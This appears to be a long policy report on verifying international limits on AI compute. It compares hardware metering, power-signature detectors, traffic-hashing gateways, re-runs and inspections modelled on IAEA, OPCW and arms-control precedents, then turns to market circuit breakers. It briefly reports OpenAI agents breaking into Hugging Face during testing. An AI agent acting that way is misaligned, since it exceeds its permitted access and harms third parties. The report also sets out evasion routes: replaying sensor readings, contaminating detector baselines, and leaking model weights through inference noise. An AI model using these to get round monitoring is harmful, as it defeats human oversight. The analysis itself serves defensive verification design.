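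Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for a treaty are the least mature. Secure metering has no working prototype. Ansari repeats a 2024 estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop it, and that it would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the secure processor that sits beside the chip and think engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

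### Recognising training by its power use

Each training step ends with an update to the model's weights, which causes a brief dip in power use that inference lacks. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether classifiers based on such signals could withstand deliberate evasion. Three studies have since tested this.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the sensors that Nvidia builds into its chips, which report power, temperature and memory use once a second. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around a chip's power cable. Both teams used labelled examples to teach a classifier to recognise training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also used a clamp but gave the detector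 only recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything that looked different.

| Study | Hardware and data | Ordinary workloads | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU models, 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy | 92% detected on average, 43–87% for the hardest disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200, 1,610 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
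| Kimpson | One H200, 23.4 hours, one small model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of recordings flagged; all 188 hidden episodes caught, typically within 3 seconds |

Disguising training also cut its speed by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, so a disguised run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. A violator would need more chips or more time, and either makes discovery more likely.

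A large weakness of the built-in sensors is that the operator's own software reads them, so anyone who can replay readings from an innocent job will fool any classifier. This matters less when a cloud company is checking its customers, because they don't control the underlying machines. The method could therefore support domestic rules well before it could support a treaty. An external clamp avoids the problem but requires access to the building and probably continuous monitoring on site.

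Kimpson also shows how a detector can fail unnoticed. The verifier has to record permitted work on the operator's chips before monitoring begins. If the operator slips even a small amount of training into that recording, the detector can later miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Testing the detector on known training exposes only some of these failures.

None of the three studies used more than eight GPUs at once, and false alarms become a serious problem at scale. One alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 alarms an hour in a facility with 100,000 chips. A large training run uses thousands of chips at the same time, so a verifier could probably ignore isolated alarms, but this still needs to be shown. Kimpson also did not test the detector against an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat it.

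### Recording what enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that would sit between a data centre and the outside world. It hashes all traffic in both directions and sends the verifier only the hashes. The verifier can later pick any hash and require the operator to produce the original data inside a closed facility, where re-running the declared work shows whether it would have generated that data. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because each can inspect what the other's equipment sends by using optical splitters, a type of network tap that copies the data passing through a cable.

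The gateway would catch an operator trying to send out the results of undeclared work, provided there is no other route out, such as radio signals or the power line. It would not detect work whose results never leave the building.

Its biggest known leak is through the AI's answers. Rounding differences make a model's output vary slightly between runs, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches, and an operator could hide information in them. In the worst case Cankaya and colleagues consider, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making inference exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. They report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software for this in 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed.

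The gateway exists only as a design and a slow software simulation. Its designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts the equipment for tapping a data centre's outside connections at less than 0.01% of the facility's cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. Tapping the much heavier traffic between chips, which could reveal hidden work directly, would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, or $20 million to $150 million.

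### Re-running work without trusting the chips

The risk of a planted weakness also makes Shavit's trusted cluster difficult to build. Two recent proposals, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which MIRI hosts, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, try to remove the need for trusted chips. They assume that the chips may be compromised and focus on controlling what information can leave the cluster, since a chip with a backdoor does little damage to secrecy if it cannot send anything out.

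Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum system in which the operator declares its work and the verifier checks it, using devices added to existing data centres and a cluster whose outgoing data is tightly restricted. Cankaya is one of the people building the technology, and wrote this before the detailed designs were finished.

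Re-runs are becoming more exact. In 2023 Shavit expected hardware noise to make two identical training runs drift apart, so his test needs the allowance ε. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for auditing fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), re-runs selected stretches of training with software that gives the same result each time. The paper also cites a program that exactly reproduces an Nvidia chip's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. If this works for whole models, a verifier could check an operator's results without owning the same chips, though an ordinary processor would be far too slow to check more than small samples.

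A zero-knowledge proof can verify a computation without re-runs or trusted hardware. It shows mathematically that the computation took place as claimed and reveals nothing else about it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares the options. Enclaves are fast but require trust in the manufacturer, and re-running saved stretches takes little compute but gives only statistical confidence. Cryptographic proofs avoid both drawbacks, but their main obstacle is still computational overhead, which Shavit considered far too high for cutting-edge training.

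*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that when a re-run doesn't match the original result, the cause may be cheating, a faulty chip or a bug in the checking software. The re-run alone can't show which, so operators can blame malfunctions, while a verifier that treats every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. Both sides would need a long period of joint testing to learn how often honest work fails the check, which would be hard to do in an emergency.

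### Asking the people who work there

Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence can help check declared sites as well as find hidden ones. Faking a training record requires engineers, and some of them may disclose it. A whistleblower can also explain what the work was for, which power sensors can't detect. Inspectors can interview different employees and compare their accounts.

The same limits apply as in the search for hidden sites, and interviews also fail when staff are good at lying. In an international dispute, a government that reveals its intelligence may also expose its sources and methods, and third countries cannot easily check the claim. Better lie detection might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it.

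### Cameras, cables and switched-off chips

If the advanced methods are not ready, states can rely on giving inspectors physical access instead. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, while only three include re-running declared work. In the system they consider sufficient, inspectors have continuous physical access, cameras watch the hardware, and the operator switches off any chips whose use nobody can verify.

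A less drastic option is to limit the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers contain very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code.

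How well it works depends on the threshold. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s on their own would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP but only seven and a half months to reach 10^24. To enforce the lower limit, inspectors could disconnect every server from the others. A server with eight H200s, which are about as fast as H100s, would then need about ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP. It has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold the largest open models, so most inference could continue, although large models would run less efficiently.

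An operator loses all of the chips' output if it switches them off, whereas cutting cables ends large-scale training and makes some inference slower or impossible. Neither method exposes the code or weights, but inspectors and cameras will see the site's layout, the equipment and perhaps the staff. For operators who refuse to let foreigners in, Shavit suggests taking sampled chips, with their storage removed, to a neutral location for inspection. That works for occasional checks but not for confirming that thousands of chips remain off.

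### Inference and reinforcement learning

Most of these methods assume that training is dangerous and inference is harmless. That assumption is getting weaker. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and the developer adjusts its weights to favour whatever worked. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can use most of the compute.

Reinforcement learning complicates several of the checks. A developer can have one set of chips generate attempts while a smaller set updates the weights. The first set may never produce the dip in power that reveals training, so a sensor would correctly report inference on most of the chips. None of the three power studies lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training workloads. Kimpson's detector caught bursts of training as short as five seconds during inference, which is encouraging for systems where the same chips do both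 jobs. Slow connections also hinder reinforcement learning less than other training, because the generating chips mainly send back text and need new weights only occasionally.

Shavit's scheme guards against forged records partly by making the operator commit to the training data before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, the operator can't do this for much of the data, because the model creates it during the run. Exactly repeatable inference would help, because the verifier could re-run a sample of the model's attempts and confirm that the model produced them.

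Snapshots of the weights may be the best way to tell the two activities apart. Shavit notes that firmware could record the weights during inference as well. The weights should stay the same week after week on a chip that serves a finished model, but keep changing on one that generates attempts for reinforcement learning. An agreement could then count the generating chips' work towards the compute threshold, so that a developer couldn't do most of a prohibited run and call it inference.

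Some dangerous activity is inference. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were already trained and were being tested, so a check that only separates training from inference would not have flagged them. A gateway like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose could have recorded their traffic, but only as hashes for someone to examine later. Designs that protect secrets by keeping content away from the verifier are poorly suited to detecting an emergency as it happens. The operator's own monitoring would have to do that, or software inside the sealed cluster that both sides have agreed may raise an alarm.

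### Readiness

Recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, though it is probably not secure enough against a determined state. Researchers have detectors that recognise most training on small numbers of GPUs. No one has demonstrated a complete system that verifies a large data centre's work against an uncooperative operator.

Within months, states that agreed to do so could send in inspectors, install cameras, disconnect cables, and confirm that chips are off. A demonstration of the network gateway could be ready in the same time, and limits on connection speed might follow soon after. Secure processors beside existing chips would take up to two years to design and test before they could be installed. Metering built into new chips could take eight years to become widespread. Harack and colleagues' estimate of five years of serious effort seems reasonable for a system that lets permitted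 work continue, but that effort has barely begun.

Companies adopted confidential computing, the most mature component, for ordinary cybersecurity rather than in response to an AI crisis. The closest precedent for the other components comes from arms control. Harack and colleagues credit new methods of verifying missiles, developed towards the end of the Cold War, with helping to make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. Those methods came a quarter of a century after the Cuban missile crisis.

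## Inspection bodies and the lessons of nuclear safeguards and arms control

Counting chips, checking seals and watching cameras requires trained inspectors, who must work for a body that both sides of an agreement accept. No such body exists for AI. People who want one usually have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA was founded in 1957, and *Treaty Verification* (2025), a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes it as an autonomous organisation within the United Nations system. The agency's safeguards use accounting and inspections to check whether states divert nuclear material to weapons.

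The IAEA has decades of experience, but mostly in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), including the United States and China, accept safeguards only through voluntary offers, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An AI agreement would most need to bind those two countries, so the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for inspections between rivals.

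### How IAEA safeguards work

Safeguards work roughly as follows:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each facility. For a new facility, it does this as soon as it decides to build.
2. Each operator measures its material and lists the type, quantity, form and location.
3. The IAEA checks the list against the operator's books. The "material unaccounted for" is the opening stock, plus receipts, minus shipments, minus the closing stock.
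4. Inspectors visit to count items, take measurements and collect samples.
5. Between visits, cameras watch the material, and numbered seals show whether anyone has opened a container.
6. Analysts compare the results with satellite images, trade data and published material, and draw a conclusion about the whole country roughly once a year.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, attributes much of the success of IAEA safeguards to cross-checking what states declare. A state that lies in its declaration also has to fool the inspectors and keep outside sources from contradicting it.

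The IAEA has about 870 safeguards staff, including about 275 inspectors who travel regularly. Its staff verified around 27,900 seals in 2021, and in 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites. The highest estimate of the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide is about the same as that number of sites, so an AI inspectorate of similar size could at least visit them all.

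Counting chips should be easier than accounting for plutonium. In a reprocessing plant, plutonium moves as liquid and powder, some of it sticks in the pipes, and every measurement has an error. If a plant handles 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1%, 80 kg could disappear without anyone being sure it had. Chips are separate items with serial numbers, so an honest count should have none missing. But inspectors can only estimate the computing done on them, as with plutonium, and a small error can hide a prohibited run. Inspectors who only counted chips would therefore learn very little about whether a company was breaking the agreement.

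### Significant quantities and inspection deadlines

The IAEA bases its inspection goals on two estimates. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for production losses. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary sets it at 8 kg for plutonium. "Conversion time" is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming it has already built the necessary plants and tested the process. Both concepts and the glossary's categories of cheating have counterparts for compute.

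| Concept | Nuclear safeguards | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | The compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP |
| Conversion time | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for pure compounds, 1–3 months for spent fuel, 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium | The time the cluster needs to reach the threshold |
| Abrupt diversion | Removing a significant quantity at once | Switching the whole cluster to a prohibited run |
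| Protracted diversion | Removing small amounts that add up | Using a few chips for a prohibited run all year |
| Concealment | Borrowing material from another site, or installing dummy fuel | Borrowing chips from another data centre, or replaying old sensor readings |

The IAEA tries to detect a diversion within about the conversion time. For compute, inspectors also need time to analyse what they find and to get the chips stopped. If i is the interval between inspections and r is the time needed to respond, the schedule works when

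i + r < C / (N × p × u)

where the right-hand side is the time that N chips need to reach the threshold C, as in the earlier calculation for hidden clusters. If the interval and response together take a week, inspectors can cover a declared cluster of up to about 41,000 H100s for a limit of 10^25 FLOP, or about 4,100 for a limit of 10^24. The IAEA averages one field activity per site every five months or so. At that pace, inspectors could cover only about 1,800 H100s for the higher limit, even if they responded instantly. Large clusters therefore need inspectors who stay on site, or equipment that reports continuously.

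The conversion time for plutonium hardly changes from year to year, but a cluster reaches the threshold sooner whenever its owner adds chips. Any inspection schedule would therefore have to change with the size of the cluster.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* includes the objection that the IAEA's significant quantities are about eight times too high, which would make the right figure for plutonium about 1 kg instead of 8 kg. If so, inspectors could meet their detection goal and still miss enough material for several bombs. The NPT does not specify these quantities, so the IAEA can revise them without a treaty amendment. An AI agreement should probably leave its thresholds to a technical body for the same reason, though the IAEA has kept the 8 kg figure for decades.

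### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq declared under its safeguards agreement. After the war, inspectors to whom the UN Security Council had given much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors had been visiting. The earlier inspections were mainly meant to check whether Iraq's declaration was correct, and inspectors had little authority to find out whether it was complete.

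In 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2 to strengthen its safeguards. Some of the proposed measures needed new legal authority, so the IAEA approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. Under the protocol, a state reports more of its nuclear activities, and inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

The protocol only binds states that accept it. The same is true of a change the IAEA's board made in 2005, which tightened a lighter set of rules for countries with very little nuclear material. Twenty years later some of those countries had still not accepted the change, and the IAEA reported that it could no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for them. An AI agreement that began with declared data centres and left hidden ones for later could face similar delays.

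### North Korea's withdrawal

In 1992 IAEA samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency demanded access to two suspect sites in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal during talks with the United States. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

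The IAEA's inspectors detected the problem early, but nobody could make North Korea open the buildings. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also allows a member to leave with three months' notice. Diplomats then had almost four years before North Korea's first nuclear test. If a government expelled inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the cluster could perform 10^25 FLOP in three days. A notice period would therefore be useful only if the chips stayed off until it ended.

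### Iran's changing access

Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally under its 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the inspectors never made the visit and that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the facility is.

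IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said in a November 2025 statement that inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the attacks had not hit. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but have had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council that same month, fifteen months after inspectors lost access to the bombed sites.

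Grossi told the Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister replied in November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Grossi rules out confirming Iran's nuclear programme is peaceful without inspectors*). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

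Before the first attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That is up to ten significant quantities, with a conversion time of one to three weeks if it is a pure compound. Inspectors have been unable to track it for almost 18 months. The IAEA now states that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it, though Libnanews points out that this is not evidence of diversion. An AI agreement would need to specify in advance what happens when inspectors can no longer see a declared cluster, because similar uncertainty could otherwise last for years.

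Iran declared the site at Isfahan one day before the attack. Nothing shows that the declaration led to the attack, but other governments may worry that declaring their most important data centres would give an attacker a list of targets. They might demand protection from attack in return.

### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspection. Its Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours of receiving the request.

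Before a challenge inspection, the OPCW must notify the host at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. The host must start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108 hours of it, so five days can pass between notice and entry. Chemical weapons work often leaves residues that sampling can detect long afterwards, but an operator can erase computer logs in minutes, and a large cluster could finish a prohibited run in five days. A challenge inspection for AI would need to begin within hours, and it would work much better if tamper-evident cameras and stored hashes were already preserving evidence.

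The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets through "managed access". The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing every room. Logging off the computers would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection, so the host would need another way to protect its secrets, such as letting inspectors read hashes or re-run sampled work inside a sealed cluster. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests a similar compromise, in which inspectors see enough to rule out prohibited training but not what the chips are doing.

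*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) lists the OPCW's power to make challenge inspections among the mechanisms that have been crucial to international agreements, but no member is known to have requested one. The power may still deter cheating, since a government planning to cheat cannot count on it remaining unused. But the lack of requests could also mean that the procedure is too politically risky to use. The accuser may have to reveal intelligence, risks finding nothing, and can expect a challenge in return. When reports of chemical attacks came from Syria, the OPCW sent fact-finding missions under separate arrangements. An AI inspectorate could avoid part of this problem by choosing some short-notice visits at random, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

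### Inspections between Washington and Moscow

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. Inspectors checked the declared numbers, watched the missiles' destruction and made short-notice visits to former bases. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check what came out. The inspections ended in 2001, after 13 years. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

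Inspectors could monitor the gates of the plants that package AI chips, counting the chips that leave without observing how they are made. There are few such plants to cover. Wasil and colleagues also suggest estimating a chip factory's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines, which would give inspectors a rough check on the count.

New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each country 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. Wasil and colleagues see these few, highly structured visits as a useful model for data centres. The visits are a good model for counting chips but a weaker one for checking workloads, because an operator can start a different program in minutes, while a country needs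 time to load extra warheads onto hundreds of missiles.

The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to restart them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After those six months, Kommersant's *How the American "better" became the enemy of the good* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In October the Kremlin was still calling for talks, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Russia warns that the world is entering a dangerous period*.

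For its last six years, the treaty limited the two largest nuclear arsenals without any on-site inspections. Each side could still watch the other's missile silos and submarine bases by satellite. Satellites cannot observe computing workloads, so an AI agreement would lose much more of its ability to verify compliance if on-site inspections stopped.

### Which tools transfer to AI

Krawec compared 24 IAEA verification tools with possible counterparts for AI. She assessed how complex each counterpart would be, whether one country or organisation could build it alone, who would want it, and whether it could be ready within a year. She discussed three of the tools in detail. Wasil and colleagues started from AI rather than from nuclear safeguards, and listed ten verification methods with precedents and ways to evade them. The table combines their examples with the cases above. Ratings are Krawec's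 only where marked.

| Tool and precedent | Use for AI | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Database of published information (IAEA) | Collecting news, company statements, patents and chip shipments | Well; Krawec rates its feasibility high |
| Satellite images (IAEA) | Finding large data centres | Well, except for small or hidden sites |
| Checks on exported arms (US Blue Lantern programme) | Confirming where chips went | Well |
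| Monitoring at factories (INF, START I) | Counting chips at packaging plants | Well |
| Itemised inventory (IAEA) | Listing all the hardware in a data centre | With changes; Krawec rates it low because no body can demand it |
| Voluntary reporting by states (IAEA) | Voluntary reporting by AI companies | With changes; Krawec rates it medium |
| Tamper-evident seals (IAEA) | Securing disconnected cables and switched-off chips | With changes; a seal cannot show what a running chip computes |
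| Challenge inspections (OPCW) | Visiting suspect data centres | With changes; they have to start within hours |
| Site inspections (IAEA) | Reviewing a developer's code and interviewing staff | With changes; they need different experts |
| Radiation measurements and environmental samples (IAEA) | None | No; computing leaves no comparable residue |
| Material balance (IAEA) | Keeping track of copies of a model | No; copying a model removes nothing from the original |

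Krawec's database would be the easiest to start. The IAEA's version searches for safeguards-related keywords, adds new items twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting it. A research group could build a public equivalent for AI without any government's permission. It would help inspectors decide where to look, but it would prove little by itself.

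Her low rating for hardware inventories is mostly for political reasons. Chips are technically simpler to inventory than nuclear material, and operators already keep lists of them for their own purposes. If governments created a body with the power to demand these lists, the main reason for the rating would disappear.

Some of the precedents are also weaker than they look. As a precedent for chips that report forbidden uses, Wasil and colleagues cite Nvidia graphics cards from 2021 that could detect and restrict mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the restriction, and by 2022 mining software had fully bypassed it. A government trying to bypass similar controls would have far greater resources than the people who did so to make money from ordinary graphics cards.

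### Is the nuclear comparison a good one?

Krawec acknowledges that critics often call an "IAEA for AI" unworkable. Their easiest objection to answer is that AI chips have many civilian uses, because uranium does too, and the IAEA inspects power stations and fuel plants without shutting them down. A data centre is harder to inspect in one respect, because a computer can switch from permitted to prohibited work far more easily than a power station can. The OPCW provides a precedent for inspecting private companies, since it inspects commercial chemical plants. It sorts chemicals into three lists by the danger they pose and more intensively inspects the plants that handle the riskier ones. But AI companies guard their code and models closely, and their rivals would gain a lot from a leak.

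A more serious objection is that AI models can be copied. Nuclear inspectors can ignore copies of a bomb design because nobody can build the bomb without uranium or plutonium, but anyone who copies a finished AI model needs only a few chips to run it. AI inspectors can therefore help prevent a dangerous model from being trained, but they cannot undo its release. Compute thresholds also fall over time, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little. A technical body can lower the thresholds, but each reduction adds smaller sites to its workload.

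AI compute is easier to monitor than nuclear material in two ways. Countries around the world can mine uranium, but almost all frontier chips come through a handful of factories. Unlike uranium, chips can also record their own activity, and network equipment can log traffic every second. The IAEA already uses some remote monitoring, but an AI inspectorate could do most of its routine work remotely and send people mainly to check the equipment. Much of that equipment is not ready for use against an uncooperative state, so this advantage is still mostly theoretical.

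The nuclear approach seems to work well for controlling hardware but poorly for controlling finished AI models. It is also better suited to an agreement that starts soon, before thresholds fall so low that they cover thousands of small sites.

### What an AI inspectorate needs in advance

Governments should settle the inspectorate's mandate before choosing equipment, since the equipment depends on what inspectors have to prove. Iraq shows that the mandate has to cover undeclared sites from the beginning. If the agreement restricts inference, the inspectorate also needs authority over that.

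The agreement should define access rights clearly enough that nobody has to negotiate them during an emergency, including the notice period, the rooms and records open to inspectors, and the ways a host may protect its secrets. New START's inspections ended after a pandemic and Iran's after a war, so the agreement also needs a fallback for periods when inspectors cannot travel. Monitoring equipment could keep running during those periods, and if it fails, the operator could disconnect the cluster until the inspectors return.

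A few hundred inspectors could probably handle routine visits, judging by the IAEA's numbers and Shavit's estimate of 232. But they would need to understand chips, networks and AI training, and AI companies pay people with those skills far more than international organisations do. States can also reject individual inspectors, so each team would need substitutes of several nationalities. Inspectors could start training before any treaty exists, using volunteer data centres in countries that already trust each other.

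Both sides need to examine seals, cameras and network taps before installing them, and agree on how to store them between visits. Designing new data centres with space for this equipment would help. The nuclear industry calls the equivalent practice "Safeguards by Design", and World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint* explains that considering inspection early reduces the risk of expensive changes later. Companies are building large data centres now, so each year's delay adds to the number that will need retrofitting.

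Even established inspectorates have budget problems. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing workload and continuing budget constraints. An AI inspectorate's workload would probably grow much faster. A small fee on every new AI chip would raise the inspectorate's income as the number of chips grew, though manufacturers would presumably pass the cost on to buyers.

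A dispute procedure has to deal with honest mistakes as well as cheating, because re-runs and power sensors will produce false alarms. A standing technical commission could handle most of them, as joint commissions did under the INF Treaty and New START. Serious cases need a deadline, and the suspected workload should stay paused until the commission decides. The Security Council is a poor final judge for an agreement between the United States and China because both can veto its decisions.

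Existing AI safety organisations have some of the necessary expertise but almost none of the authority. The safety institutes founded since 2023 by Britain, the United States and other governments mostly test models that companies give them voluntarily, and they cannot enter a data centre and count its chips. Outside evaluators can see more when a company lets them in. METR's investigators saw the agents' records at OpenAI in 2026, but only on terms the company had agreed to. Evaluators embedded permanently in a company might notice an alert like the one OpenAI received on 27 June and press for a stop. They would still depend on the company's permission, and a rival government would have little reason to trust what another country's evaluators told it. The institutes and the outside evaluators would both be good places to recruit an inspectorate's first staff.

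### Readiness

The IAEA and OPCW have decades of experience with declarations, seals, inspections and protecting secrets, but neither has a mandate to inspect AI data centres. AI safety institutes and outside evaluators understand AI models, but they have no right to inspect either.

Within months, researchers could build a public database on AI compute, companies could report more about their hardware, and friendly governments could run trial inspections. A permanent inspectorate with binding access rights, trained staff and equipment that both sides accept would take years to set up.

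Governments built the main precedents largely in response to earlier failures. The IAEA existed long before the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, but the Additional Protocol came six years after that discovery. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, five years after Iraq's gas attack on Halabja.

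## When to stop and when to resume: lessons from stock-market circuit breakers

An inspector can report an unexplained workload, but someone then has to decide whether to stop the chips. People often make such decisions badly when they have little time and a stop is expensive. A circuit breaker settles much of the decision in advance. American stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since 1988, and several AI researchers have taken them as a model.

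### The American rule

American exchanges halt all share trading when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls far enough below its previous close. The New York Stock Exchange's *MWCB FAQ* gives the thresholds for these market-wide circuit breakers.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | When it can trigger a halt | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | At least 15 minutes |
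| 13% (Level 2) | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | At least 15 minutes |
| 20% (Level 3) | Any time in the trading day | The rest of the day |

Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each happen only once a day, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the index recovers after a Level 1 halt and then falls 7% again, trading continues unless the decline reaches 13%.

After a 15-minute halt, exchanges reopen each stock with an auction, which collects the waiting orders and finds a single price at which the most shares can trade. Nobody has to show that the cause of the fall has gone away. Restarting after a Level 3 halt is more complicated, and exchanges were still revising the procedure more than thirty years after the first breakers. The New York Stock Exchange proposed a change on 16 March 2020, in the middle of a market crisis (SEC, 2020).

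The breakers were a response to the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies lost more than a fifth of its value in a day. A commission under Nicholas Brady, later US Treasury Secretary, recommended them in its 1988 report, according to Bloomberg's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* (2020). They first halted trading on 27 October 1997, when the Dow fell 7.2%. Regulators then widened the thresholds so much that the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, did not trigger them. The exchange IEX (2020) says the consensus was that a halt would have been better. The exchanges narrowed the thresholds again and changed the benchmark from the Dow to the S&P 500, which covers more of the market and made halts easier to coordinate between shares and futures.

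Regulators also introduced limits for single stocks after the flash crash. Trading in a stock stops when its price leaves a band around its average over the previous five minutes, according to the exam-preparation company CertFuel. Comparing prices with a moving average catches sudden jumps but can miss a slow decline. The market-wide rule catches slow declines because it compares prices with the previous day's close. A detector for prohibited AI runs would need both kinds of comparison, since an operator could move chips to such a run a few at a time.

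### March 2020 and January 2016

After 1997 the market-wide breaker did not halt trading for more than 22 years, then halted it four times in ten days. On 9 March 2020, during the early spread of Covid-19, the S&P 500 fell 7% within six minutes of the opening (Texas Public Radio, *How Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work*, 2020). According to the law firm Sidley (2020), prices rose slightly after the halt, then fell again and ended the day lower still. The same thing happened on 12 and 16 March. On 18 March the halt came around midday, and the index finished more than 5% down.

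The halts did not end the decline, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses trade-by-trade data to estimate their effect. Just after reopening, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, but trading volume rose and buyers returned to the stocks that had fallen most. The paper concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market. It also finds that exchanges reopened at noticeably different times, although they all follow the same rule.

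The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, also judged circuit breakers favourably in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. When the SEC asked for an official study, the exchanges formed a working group with industry advisers, which published its *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* in 2021, a year after the halts. The exchanges were therefore evaluating a breaker they ran themselves, and an AI halt would need a reviewer with less at stake.

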